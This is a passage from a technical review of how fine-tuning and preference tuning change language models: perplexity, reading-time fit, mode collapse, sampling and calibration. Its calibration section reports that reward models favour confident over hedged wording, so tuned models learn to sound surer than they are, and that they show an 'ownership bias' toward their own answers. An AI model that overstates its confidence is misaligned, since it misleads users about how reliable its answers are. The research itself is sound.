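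This doesn't show that the tuned model plans, because text full of stock passages is easier to predict by any method. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the tuned model's future text is more predictable. The probes also worked better when they used the base model's activations to predict the tuned model's text than the other way round. This supports the view that the tuned model's answers are a narrower, more predictable part of what the base model can already write.

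### Does acting require a predictable future?

Li and colleagues argue that the trade-off between acting and predicting may be fundamental. A long answer depends on hundreds of choices that have to fit together. If each sampled token has a 0.1% chance of derailing the answer, a 1,000-token answer has a 63% chance of going wrong somewhere, and the model then builds on its mistake. Planning also works better with less randomness, because an agent that can choose its next state will do at least as well as one whose next state is partly random.

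A good agent should therefore keep its own future predictable, but a good predictor has to preserve all the uncertainty in real documents, including where an author might change the subject or contradict an earlier sentence. Li and colleagues conclude that a model with a fixed capacity must get worse at one to get better at the other, even with better tuning methods.

This argument is convincing for a single prompt, since one set of probabilities can't be both narrow and wide, but it is weaker for a whole model. A model could use narrow probabilities after a user's question and wide ones in the middle of a news story, provided it could tell the two situations apart. The trade-off would then depend on whether the two tasks compete for the network's capacity, which these experiments don't measure. Later results from Kang and colleagues also suggest that the size of the trade-off varies between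 models. Turning Mistral Small 24B into an assistant raised its perplexity by between 4% and 30%, depending on the set of conversations, while the perplexity of other models rose several times more.

### Format, overconfidence and retraining

One simpler explanation for the higher perplexity is the format of the text. Chat models learn from conversations in which special markers surround each turn, so a bare newspaper article is unfamiliar input. Kuribayashi, Oseki and Baldwin (2023), in *Psychometric Predictive Power of Large Language Models*, noticed that tuned models tend to predict phrases such as "Sure, here is my answer" at the start of a sentence, so they excluded the first word of each sentence. The tuned models still had higher perplexity. On newspaper text, Llama 2 7B had a perplexity of 76 and its Chat version had 153. Both figures are high partly because the models were given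 each sentence without the ones before it.

Removing the first words corrects only the most obvious effect of format. Kang and colleagues asked tuned models to continue as the user when generating replies, but don't say whether the models got the same request before scoring human replies. A cleaner test would score an article twice, once on its own and once as the assistant's reply to a request for that article. If the two scores differed greatly, format would explain much of the loss.

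Tuned models might also predict worse because they are overconfident, which a higher temperature might fix. Temperature doesn't change the order of the probabilities, so if overconfidence were the only fault, a tuned model would still rank the possible next tokens as well as its base model. Li and colleagues tested this with the Shannon Game, in which a model guesses the next token until it is right. The passages came from LAMBADA, a collection of stories used to test whether a model can predict a passage's final word.

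| Model | Average wrong guesses | Exactly correct |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, base | 7.6 | 68.4% |
| Llama 2 7B, tuned | 10.0 | 56.7% |
| Llama 2 70B, base | 6.2 | 67.6% |
| Llama 2 70B, tuned | 8.6 | 66.5% |

The tuned models ranked the right token lower on average, so changing the temperature can't fully reverse the decline in prediction. It might reverse some of it, especially in the larger model, whose top-ranked token was right almost as often as before tuning. An unfamiliar format could also disturb a model's rankings, so the Shannon Game can't distinguish the effect of format from a real loss of knowledge.

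In the retraining experiment, the tuned models remained behind the base models after further training on the target text, but Li and colleagues don't state how long that training lasted. A model that starts behind will normally stay behind for a while if both models receive the same training. The result therefore supports their modest claim that the lost ability isn't trivial to recover, but it doesn't show that the ability is gone from the network. To determine that, we would need to know whether the gap keeps shrinking as training continues.

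### Do tuned models match what readers expect?

Models can be tested against readers' expectations as well as written text, because people usually spend longer on a word they didn't expect. Psycholinguists measure how unexpected a word is by its surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability a model gives it. They then check whether surprisal helps predict reading times after accounting for each word's length and frequency.

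Kuribayashi and colleagues did this with 26 models and two sets of reading times. The Dundee Corpus records eye movements, and the Natural Stories Corpus records how quickly people read at their own pace. Direct comparisons between base and tuned models gave mixed results. On Dundee, tuning lowered the score for Llama 2 7B from 10.33 to 8.97 but raised the score for Falcon 7B from 9.08 to 11.18. On Natural Stories, surprisal from all five tuned Llama 2 and Falcon models fitted reading times slightly better than that from their base models.

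These scores are hard to interpret on their own because recent base models that predict text worse tend to fit reading times better. On Natural Stories, the smallest GPT-2 had a perplexity of 94 and a score of 15.6, while Llama 2 70B had a perplexity of 38 and a score of 4.5. *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly* (2025) cites earlier work that traces this mainly to nouns, verbs and other content words, which large models predict better than readers do.

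Tuning raised the perplexity of all five Llama 2 and Falcon models. If this had made them resemble weaker base models, they should have fitted reading times much better. Kuribayashi and colleagues therefore compared each tuned model's fit with the fit they would expect from a base model of the same perplexity. The tuned models fitted worse than expected in 32 of 34 combinations of model, measure and corpus. One of the two GPT-3.5 models in this comparison, which OpenAI had tuned with SFT, was an exception to the rise in perplexity. It predicted both texts better than the GPT-3 model did, although OpenAI may not have built it from that model.

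The pattern persisted when Kuribayashi and colleagues told tuned models to predict the next word. Asking for simple grammar improved some scores, but no prompt brought a tuned model up to the level of the best small base models. The researchers also asked models to rank the words in a sentence by how hard they were to read, and the rankings barely correlated with real reading times. All the models date from 2023 or earlier, so newer chat models might behave differently.

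Later research confirms that fitting reading times and predicting text are separate abilities. In *Reverse-Engineering the Reader* (2024), training models to fit reading times made them worse at predicting the next word. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026) links a good fit to reading times with predictions that resemble simple statistics of short word sequences.

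*An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* (2026) reports that researchers fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 on garden-path sentences, which mislead readers about their structure, such as "The horse raced past the barn fell". The model's perplexity on Natural Stories rose from 53 to 80, but it fitted reading times on ordinary text better. On new garden-path sentences, it accounted for 73% to 83% of the extra time people needed, compared with 7% to 19% before tuning. A model can therefore become much worse at predicting text while becoming better at predicting how people read. Tuning Llama 2 7B raised its perplexity on Natural Stories by a similar proportion, from 45 to 64, but improved the surprisal score only from 6.4 to 7.1.

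## Which stage of training narrows the range of outputs?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually narrows the range of a chat model's answers before preference tuning begins, though researchers often blame RLHF for the narrowing. Later stages often narrow the range further. How much each stage contributes depends on the model, its training data and how researchers measure variety.

### The text-davinci-002 episode

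The idea that RLHF causes mode collapse spread partly through *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a 2022 post by janus about text-davinci-002, an instruction-following model from OpenAI. When janus asked "are bugs real?", the model almost always replied that there was no one answer, often with token probabilities above 99%. OpenAI's older base model, davinci, gave varied replies. When janus asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, text-davinci-002 strongly favored 97, while davinci spread its probability fairly evenly and only slightly favored 42.

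Raising the temperature didn't fix this. At 1.4 the answers hardly changed, and at 1.9 they turned into nonsense before they diverged from the model's usual reply. Janus also changed words in the middle of an answer and let the model continue. It usually worked the new words into the answer, then returned to almost the same ending. But the collapse didn't happen with some prompts. When the prompt imitated a Python session, text-davinci-002 produced a more even spread of random numbers than davinci did.

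The post's title originally included "due to RLHF". Janus later added a correction because several credible sources had reported that OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF. Over several months, Janus had attributed the model's behaviour to RLHF in discussions with dozens of people, and nobody had objected. OpenAI then disclosed that it had used SFT on answers written by people and on model outputs that human raters had scored 7 out of 7.

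With the correction, the post is evidence that SFT can cause mode collapse, but it doesn't rule out a contribution from preference tuning. Raters had chosen many of the SFT examples, and Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, said that the model outputs among them came from a mix of previously trained models. If some of those were RLHF models, the SFT model could have learned their narrow range of answers.

In 2023, other researchers at Conjecture, where janus had worked on the post, compared text-davinci-002 with its base model, code-davinci-002, and with text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF. The RLHF model did not have text-davinci-002's strong preference for 97. Across four prompts for random numbers, two of them from the original post, the base model did not consistently have higher entropy than the tuned models. On another prompt it had the lowest entropy of the three, although text-davinci-002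 didn't seem to answer that prompt with a number.

They concluded that they knew of no strong argument that RLHF causes more collapse than supervised fine-tuning (SFT). RLHF usually includes a KL penalty, they noted, and SFT usually doesn't, but the penalty does little to prevent collapse when its coefficient, β, is small. They tested only a few prompts and mostly measured the entropy of a single number. Such measurements could miss the collapse in Christiano's example of a model that ends every story with a wedding, because the model may still have many choices at each token along the way. They later added a note that OpenAI's GPT-4 report showed an RLHF model with lower entropy and worse calibration than its base model.

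In *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, an ICLR workshop paper, O'Mahony and colleagues (2024) trained a series of models in a controlled pipeline. After each step, they measured diversity both in the predictions for individual tokens and in the finished outputs. SFT and reward-based tuning affected the two kinds of diversity differently, so whether a stage appears harmful can depend on which kind is measured.

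### Drawing from a stated distribution

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, used a task with a known correct distribution. They told a model to give one answer at random according to stated probabilities, such as A 70% of the time and B 30%, and repeated the request 200 times. They calculated the total variation distance between the distribution of answers and the target. The five targets were a fair coin, a 70/30 split, an even choice from 1 to 5, and two uneven distributions over five options.

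For comparison with the average scores, a model that always gave the single most likely answer would score 0.54 on these targets. A model that ignored the stated probabilities and chose evenly among the options would score about 0.20. Even a perfect sampler would score about 0.04, because 200 random draws rarely match the target exactly.

| Model | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
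| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

Tuning raised the average error in all three families, and a second set of runs gave the same order. The tuned Qwen model scored the same on all five targets as a model that always gives one answer. The one exception to the rise in error was Llama on the 70/30 split, where tuning reduced the error from 0.15 to 0.02.

Mistral is the most useful case for judging the role of RLHF, because its developer describes the tuned version as the product of SFT without RLHF. Its error still more than doubled, which shows that a model can collapse without an RLHF stage of its own. RLHF might have contributed indirectly, if the SFT examples included text from RLHF-tuned models. *Generative AI mode collapse*, a commentary on the writer Gwern Branwen's website, suggests that models without RLHF have picked up ChatGPT's narrowness because developers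 train on its outputs. The commentary gives no measurements, but the explanation is plausible.

Jang and colleagues also tested OLMo 2 7B, which the Allen Institute for AI has released in a separate version for each stage of training. The average error was 0.236 for the base model, 0.321 after SFT, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after RLVR. On this test, SFT and DPO raised the error by similar amounts (0.085 and 0.090), and RLVR added a further 0.031.

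These differences don't show what each method would do on its own. The developers applied DPO to a model that had already been through SFT, and RLVR to one that had been through both. To measure their separate effects, researchers would have to apply each method to the base model and also test the combinations.

### Is the cause tuning or just more training?

More next-token training on a large body of text didn't cause the collapse. To check whether further training of any kind disturbs a model's probabilities, Jang and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Coder, which Qwen's developers made by continuing to pretrain the base model on trillions of tokens, without instruction tuning. Its average error was 0.168, slightly better than the original base model's 0.203, while the instruction-tuned version had an error of 0.540.

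In a second check, Jang and colleagues varied the amount of tuning. They subtracted the base model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) from those of the released tuned model to get the tuning update, then added different amounts of that update to the base model. Adding half of it, for example, gives a model halfway between the two. They tried six amounts, including one larger than the full update.

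| Share of the update added | OLMo 2, base to SFT | Qwen2.5, base to tuned |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.236 | 0.198 |
| 25% | 0.234 | 0.248 |
| 50% | 0.254 | 0.291 |
| 75% | 0.274 | 0.379 |
| 100% | 0.317 | 0.459 |
| 125% | 0.410 | 0.519 |

The error rose with the size of the update, apart from a negligible dip at 25% for OLMo 2. The models also put more probability on a single answer. On average, Qwen's most likely answer had a probability of 0.59 with none of the update, 0.85 with the full update and 0.95 at 125%.

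This experiment also addressed a weakness in the first comparison. Base models don't reliably follow bare instructions, so Jang and colleagues had shown them three example questions and answers before each request, while the tuned models got a plain request in their usual chat format. The examples might have increased variety, or the chat format might have reduced it. In the weight experiment, every version got the same prompt with examples. With that prompt, the fully tuned Qwen model scored 0.459 instead of 0.540, so the prompt accounted for roughly a quarter of its gap with the base model and the weights for the rest. For OLMo 2 after SFT, the prompt made almost no difference.

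The update contains all the changes from tuning, so the test can't identify which part narrows the answers. Qwen's update, for example, combines several stages, including DPO.

The targets are also artificial, because each prompt stated the probabilities, whereas a researcher simulating a survey wants the model to supply them. A tuned model may respond to a request for "A 70% of the time" as if it had one best answer, since training usually rewards single replies. Jang and colleagues found that tuned models could often describe a distribution accurately even when they failed to sample from it, so sampling errors don't necessarily mean that the models have lost the knowledge.

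All the base models in these comparisons have 7 or 8 billion parameters. Jang and colleagues also tested five other tuned models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their average errors ranged from 0.29 to 0.47, but without matching base models, we can't tell how much of the error came from tuning. Springer, Advani and colleagues report in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* that the loss of variety in meaning from SFT is worse in larger models, so the results from small models may understate the loss in larger ones.

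### How much of the loss comes from SFT?

In other measurements of OLMo 2 7B, SFT accounts for a larger share of the loss of variety. Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, sampled ten answers to each prompt at every stage and fed them one after another to a separate base model. If the earlier answers make the next one much easier to predict, the set is repetitive. The final score also reflects how plausible each answer is, so that random text doesn't count as variety.

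| Stage of OLMo 2 7B | Error on stated distributions | Variety, AlpacaEval prompts | Variety, NoveltyBench prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.236 | 0.481 | 0.481 |
| SFT | 0.321 | 0.329 | 0.369 |
| DPO | 0.411 | 0.286 | 0.312 |
| RLVR | 0.442 | 0.281 | 0.303 |

The first column repeats the error values from Jang and colleagues, where higher is worse. The other two columns are variety scores from Khoriaty and colleagues, where higher means more varied. AlpacaEval contains general requests to an assistant, and NoveltyBench contains prompts with many good answers. SFT accounts for 41% of the total change in the first column, 76% in the second and 63% in the third.

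Different ways of prompting the base model may explain some of this disagreement. Khoriaty and colleagues gave it each request without examples, so some of its replies may have strayed from the request. Such replies add variety that SFT removes by teaching the model to answer. Jang and colleagues' three examples showed the base model what kind of answer to give, so SFT had less of this variety to remove.

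The stage that narrows outputs most can also differ between models in the same family. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measured the branching factor, which is roughly the number of plausible ways a text can continue at each step. For OLMo 2 7B, SFT reduced it by 42.3% and DPO by 20.5%. For the 13B model, SFT reduced it by 14.9% and DPO by 25.6%. In a separate set of story-writing models, SFT caused the largest drop. DPO and PPO (the algorithm most closely associated with RLHF) caused further drops of similar size.

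### The same stages with different data

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) show how much the training data matter. They studied three versions of OLMo 3 7B, all trained from the same base model. During SFT, Think learned to reason at length from about 2.3 million examples written by two other models. Instruct started from the SFT version of Think and had a second round of SFT on data from a wider range of sources. Both then went through DPO and RLVR. The RL-Zero models went directly from the base model to reinforcement learning, without SFT or DPO.

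The researchers sampled 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows the change in variety at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety.

| Version | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

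In Think, nearly all of the loss occurred during SFT. But Instruct began its own SFT with 38% of the base model's variety and finished it with 62%, so SFT on broader data restored some of what the narrower examples had removed. DPO then removed much more variety from Instruct than from Think, probably because Instruct had more left. The two versions ended with similar amounts.

RL-Zero shows that reinforcement learning doesn't always narrow a model's outputs much, even without a KL penalty. Its rewards came mostly from checks such as correct answers or working code, so the result is only weak evidence of what RLHF would do if applied directly to a base model. RL-Zero was also much less capable than Think. It solved between 50% and 61% of a set of school math problems on the first attempt, while Think solved 93%. More training might have narrowed RL-Zero further.

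Some of the lost variety consists of mistakes. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers, less than 10% of the drop in variety remained on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, but 83% remained on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows formatting instructions. Removing mistakes is good for a programming assistant, but it could spoil a simulation of students, because the researcher wants to reproduce their mistakes too.

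Reasoning models show a similar early loss of diversity. *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* (Dang et al., 2025) measured how often a model solves a problem at least once in several attempts. This rate fell during SFT and did not recover with reinforcement learning, because the model increasingly repeated one line of reasoning and one final answer.

These results make "RLHF" a misleading name for all training after pretraining. People often use it that way, as in the original title of janus's post, but comparing a base model with a finished chat model can't show which stage narrowed the range of outputs. SFT isn't the only cause, since DPO narrowed the range substantially further in OLMo 2 and in the Instruct version of OLMo 3.

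### Narrowness in the base model

SFT might also bring out preferences that the base model already has. Fortier, Chen and West (*Is Convergence Inevitable?*, 2026) found that several answers to the same open-ended prompt were already very similar after SFT in Tülu 3 and OLMo 3, and that DPO and RLVR made them only slightly more alike. To find out where the similarity came from, they fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors. The metaphors taught the format "[topic] is a [something]" but didn't include the topics or images the researchers planned to test.

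The model still came to favour one image to some degree for four of the five topics, such as a river for time. The fine-tuning data contained no such metaphor, so the preference must have come from pretraining.

Fortier and colleagues then added one metaphor for each topic to the training data. When the metaphor used the model's most common image for that topic, that image appeared in 48% to 92% of new answers, depending on the topic. When the metaphor used the sixth most common image, that image appeared in only 1% to 12%. One example that compared time to a sandwich had no visible effect, and the model still compared time to a river in 48% of answers.

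They conclude that SFT can amplify a preference but can't introduce one. Their results support only a weaker conclusion, because the model did learn the sandwich metaphor after five to seven copies. The choice of a river clearly came from pretraining, but the general examples could still have made the model choose it more often. Fortier and colleagues also found that some prompts make a base model converge on its most common answers without tuning.

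Base models also made large errors in the sampling test. All three in the first comparison had errors above 0.20 on both uneven five-option targets. Their average errors, 0.19 to 0.20, were about what a model would get by ignoring the stated probabilities and choosing evenly. They used the probabilities to some extent, since Mistral's error on the 70/30 split was 0.03, compared with 0.20 for an even choice. But much of their advantage over tuned models came from spreading their answers out rather than matching the requested proportions.

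## Do tuned models still know how likely they are to be right?

A base model's confidence usually matches its accuracy fairly well on questions with a short factual answer, while tuned models tend to be overconfident. Tuned models are often still more confident in answers that are more likely to be right, so researchers can correct part of the overconfidence by rescaling the probabilities. How overconfident a model appears also depends on how researchers measure its confidence.

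### Expected calibration error

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort a model's answers into bins by confidence and find the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of correct answers. ECE is the average gap, with each bin weighted by the number of answers in it. Suppose a model answers 100 questions:

| Average confidence | Answers | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
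|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | 42 | 84% | 0.11 |
| 75% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 0.05 |
| 55% | 20 | 12 | 60% | 0.05 |

ECE = 0.5 × 0.11 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.08

The model is underconfident in the bottom row. ECE uses the size of each gap, not its direction, so this underconfidence adds to the total instead of cancelling the overconfidence in the rows above.

A low ECE doesn't make a model's confidence useful, since this model could also have reached zero by giving every answer 75%. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out that ECE also depends on how researchers choose the bins, and describes two other common measures. The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, counting a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Like log loss, it is a proper scoring rule. AUROC is the chance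 that a random correct answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, so it is 0.5 for a model whose confidence carries no information and 1 for a perfect ranking. Because AUROC depends only on the ranking, a badly overconfident model can still score high.

### Three readings of confidence

Researchers estimate a model's confidence from the probability of an answer token, the agreement between repeated samples, or a percentage written in its output. For example, if a researcher asks for the capital of Australia, the token "Canberra" might have a probability of 0.8, and 40 of 50 sampled answers (80%) might name Canberra. If the researcher then asks how sure the model is, the output might be "95%".

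If every answer is a single token and sampling uses a temperature of 1, the token probability and the sample share will agree, apart from random variation. They can differ when the model can phrase an answer in several ways or writes out its reasoning first. The stated percentage is also generated text and need not match the probability of "Canberra".

### The early evidence

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested Anthropic's base models on multiple-choice questions. When the prompt listed the options with letters, the largest model, with 52 billion parameters, gave each letter a probability close to how often it was correct. But replacing one option with "none of the above" made calibration much worse.

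Kadavath and colleagues also ran what they call a quick experiment on models after RLHF. The models looked very miscalibrated, but setting the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on three sets of questions. We would expect this if RLHF had mainly sharpened the base model's probabilities. Kadavath and colleagues warn that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort the probabilities in ways that changing the temperature can't fix.

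Temperature works better here than it did on text-davinci-002, whose answers turned into nonsense before they became more varied. A multiple-choice question involves only one choice among a few options, whereas raising the temperature in free text makes unlikely tokens more common at every step, and the mistakes accumulate. A single temperature may also suit some tokens better than others. In *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) predicted a separate temperature for each token, which improved the calibration of RLHF models by 10% to 50% over earlier methods.

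OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) plotted the model's calibration on multiple-choice questions before and after post-training. The pretrained model was well calibrated, and post-training made its calibration significantly worse. Few developers have published such a comparison since. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the reports for nine recent models or model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and OLMo 3, and found no calibration results. They present the check as an illustration rather than a full survey.

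### Why next-token training calibrates meanings

In multiple-choice tests, a model answers with a single token. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models are also calibrated when they answer in their own words. The researchers sampled many answers to each question and grouped those with the same meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one answer. They took the share of samples in the largest group as the model's confidence, and counted the model as right if that group's answer was correct.

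Pretraining optimizes a model only to predict the next token, so it isn't obvious why this kind of calibration should appear. Nakkiran and colleagues explain it in three steps.

The first step links calibration to log loss. Suppose a model has a confidence of 70% on a set of questions but is right on only 60% of them. It could lower its loss by making every answer in the largest group less likely until the group's share fell to 60%, and making the other answers more likely to match. The average loss per question would fall by

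0.6 ln(0.6/0.7) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.3) ≈ 0.023

A miscalibrated model can therefore always reduce its loss with an adjustment that depends only on its confidence. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that the reverse also holds, so a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no such adjustment would reduce its loss.

The second step assumes that the model has learned all the easy improvements during pretraining. Developers watch the loss on text outside the training data and stop training before that loss starts to rise, so an easy way to reduce it is unlikely to remain. The assumption is plausible, but mathematicians have proved only weaker versions of it.

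The third step is to determine when the adjustment is easy to learn. A language model writes one token at a time, so it must start adjusting the probability of a Paris-type answer at the first token. Before it writes an answer, it therefore needs to estimate how often its answers will fall into each group, though it doesn't need to know which answer is correct. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small addition to the network could make the adjustment if these estimates were available at every token, but they don't prove that training would produce that addition.

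This argument depends on log loss, so it doesn't apply after RLHF, DPO or RLVR. Without a KL penalty, RLVR favours always giving the answer most likely to be right, even if it is right only 60% of the time. A model trained this way could still be calibrated, but the theory gives no reason to expect it. SFT does use log loss, so the theory allows for calibration after SFT, at least on questions that resemble the training examples.

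Reasoning before answering can also break calibration, even in a base model. Reasoning helps on a hard math problem because the model usually can't predict its final answer until it has worked through the steps. For the same reason, it lacks the estimate it would need at the first token to be calibrated.

### How the predictions held up

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 tests on Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used two sets of math problems and two sets of factual questions, and drew 50 answers to each question at a temperature of 1. The models answered in a word or phrase or in a full sentence, and on the math problems they also answered after written reasoning.

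Base models that answered without reasoning were nearly always well calibrated, as the theory predicts. This was true of short answers and full sentences, and even of models with a billion parameters or fewer. More accurate models weren't better calibrated.

Many of the tuned models were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident. To separate the effects of two stages of tuning, Nakkiran and colleagues compared the base Mistral 7B model with a version tuned with SFT and another tuned with both SFT and DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the base and SFT versions were better calibrated. This result fits the theory, but it comes from only one series of models.

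Written reasoning can make a model underconfident or overconfident. Base models that reasoned became underconfident on math because their most common answer was almost always right, but only a modest share of the samples gave it. For example, if 55 of 100 samples agree and such answers are right 98% of the time, the model is 43 points underconfident. Tuned models that reasoned were underconfident on grade-school problems but overconfident on harder ones.

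To test the proposed mechanism directly, Nakkiran and colleagues also gave five Qwen2.5 base models a small amount of extra training to predict the distribution of their own final answers from the question alone. Models that learned this easily also tended to be well calibrated. Most of the cases where both prediction and calibration were poor involved written reasoning, so this evidence isn't fully independent of the earlier result.

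All these results concern only the most common answer. A model that correctly assigns that answer a 70% probability could still divide the other 30% wrongly. Nakkiran and colleagues consider calibration over every possible answer too strong to expect in general. Simulating survey respondents requires the right probability for each answer, so good calibration on trivia is not enough.

### Does SFT or RLHF do the damage?

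In an earlier study, *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) found instead that SFT caused most of the harm to calibration and that RLHF added no significant harm. They tuned LLaMA 7B, an early Meta model, and measured its calibration on ordinary text, on names in Wikipedia passages and on multiple-choice questions.

Calibration after SFT depended heavily on the training data. Alpaca, a set of answers generated by an OpenAI model, harmed calibration more than OpenAssistant's human-written conversations did. On multiple-choice questions, one pass through the OpenAssistant data improved calibration, but further passes quickly made it worse. Zhu and colleagues suspect that Alpaca did more harm because its examples are less varied.

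These results can fit the theory, because log loss rewards calibration on the text a model trains on. After several passes through a small, narrow set of answers, a model may fit those answers too closely and do worse on everything else. SFT on larger and more varied data might do less harm, which could explain why the SFT version of Mistral 7B did better. The two studies also measured different things, since Zhu and colleagues used token probabilities and Nakkiran and colleagues used agreement between samples.

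The finding about RLHF is weaker. Zhu and colleagues applied RLHF to a model that SFT on Alpaca had already left poorly calibrated. They also used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. In their SFT experiments, LoRA harmed calibration less than ordinary training did, so it may have limited the harm from RLHF too.

Newer models are still worse calibrated after tuning than before it. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) compared six pairs of base and tuned models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. They tested each tuned model twice, once with the base model's plain prompt and once with the chat format. The table gives ECE, calculated from the probabilities of the answer tokens.

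| Model | Base | Tuned, plain prompt | Tuned, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

When tested with a plain prompt, tuning raised ECE by an average of 0.131. The chat format added another 0.027, only about a sixth of the total increase. Accuracy rose by almost five percentage points over the same two steps, even though the models' probabilities became less reliable. In each family, calibration worsened less in the larger model than in the smaller one. This comparison can't separate the effects of SFT and preference tuning because it includes only finished tuned models.

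### Tuned models are more sensitive to wording

A model's confidence depends partly on how a question is worded, though it should depend only on what the question means. In *Mapping from Meaning*, Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested how much wording matters for Llama 2 7B and its Chat version, using 1,000 questions from each of two trivia sets. They drew 12 answers per question, either all to one wording or spread over several paraphrases, and used the variation among them to predict which were wrong. The scores below are AUROC as a percentage.

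| Questions and model | One wording | Six paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, base | 87.5 | 88.1 |
| TriviaQA, Chat | 79.2 | 83.6 |
| Natural Questions, base | 77.8 | 77.9 |
| Natural Questions, Chat | 68.1 | 73.1 |

Paraphrasing hardly helped the base model, but it closed about half of the Chat model's gap on both sets. A single wording therefore represents the Chat model's uncertainty less well than the base model's. Even with a single wording, the Chat model could still tell right answers from wrong ones far better than chance, so tuning hadn't erased the information about which answers were likely to be right.

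Cox and colleagues also estimated the share of the variation that came from differences between paraphrases rather than between answers to the same wording. With two paraphrases and six answers to each, this share on Natural Questions was 25.5% for the base model and 32.1% for the Chat model. Even a model unaffected by wording would have a share of about 16.7%, because the two sets of answers would differ a little by chance. The Chat model also had a higher share in every other comparison, though with six paraphrases the difference was only about one percentage point.

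Cox and colleagues interpret the result as evidence that post-training makes the model overfit to particular wordings. Their experiment shows the greater sensitivity but doesn't establish its cause, and it compares only one pair of models from 2023.

### Confidence stated in words

Most people who use a chat model never see its token probabilities, so they rely on its wording. According to Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, Tian and colleagues found in 2023 that the confidence that tuned models stated in words was better calibrated than their token probabilities. This finding encouraged researchers to ask models how sure they were.

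Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested this with the same six pairs of models. For each question, they presented the four answers one at a time and asked the model whether each was correct. They then took the probability the model gave to "true", or asked it for a percentage or a verbal rating from "very low" to "very high". The table shows the average ECE across the six pairs, with the tuned models in chat format.

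| Measure of confidence | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "true" | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Stated percentage | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| Verbal rating | 0.34 | 0.50 |

Only one in four answers is correct, so a model that rated every answer 100% certain would have an ECE of 0.75. The tuned models' stated percentages gave an ECE close to that. The base models also did poorly when they had to state a percentage, so a calibrated model can't necessarily describe its confidence. The test is harsh because most of the answers are wrong. A model might give sensible percentages for its own answers and still be too ready to accept someone else's wrong ones.

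Tuned models were more confident in an answer when it appeared in the assistant's turn than when a user supplied the same answer. The difference averaged 18 percentage points when models stated their confidence as a percentage and 16 when confidence was measured by the probability they gave to "true". Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this an ownership bias. Presenting the model's answer as the user's reduces overconfidence without further training.

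Part of this overconfidence may come from reward models. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) used an OpenAssistant reward model to score answers worded with different degrees of certainty. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, statements with added certainty 0.82, and hedged statements −1.86. A model trained to raise this score would learn to avoid saying "probably", even when that is the honest answer. The language models in the study still preferred confident wording to hedges at the maximum temperature.

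### Reasoning models

Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks also tends to increase confidence. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3-8B on math problems with GRPO and tested it on a competition exam. Its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. Accuracy also improved, but the model became overconfident even in its wrong answers. Qwen3-8B had already been through post-training, so this result shows the effect of further reinforcement learning, not the full difference from a base model.

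An ordinary correctness reward doesn't depend on the confidence a model states. *CALIBER* (2026) describes one remedy, which is to add a reward based on the Brier score. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right and the model states a confidence of q, the expected penalty is 0.6(1 − q)² + 0.4q², which is lowest at q = 0.6. In theory, the model then does best by stating its true chance of being right.

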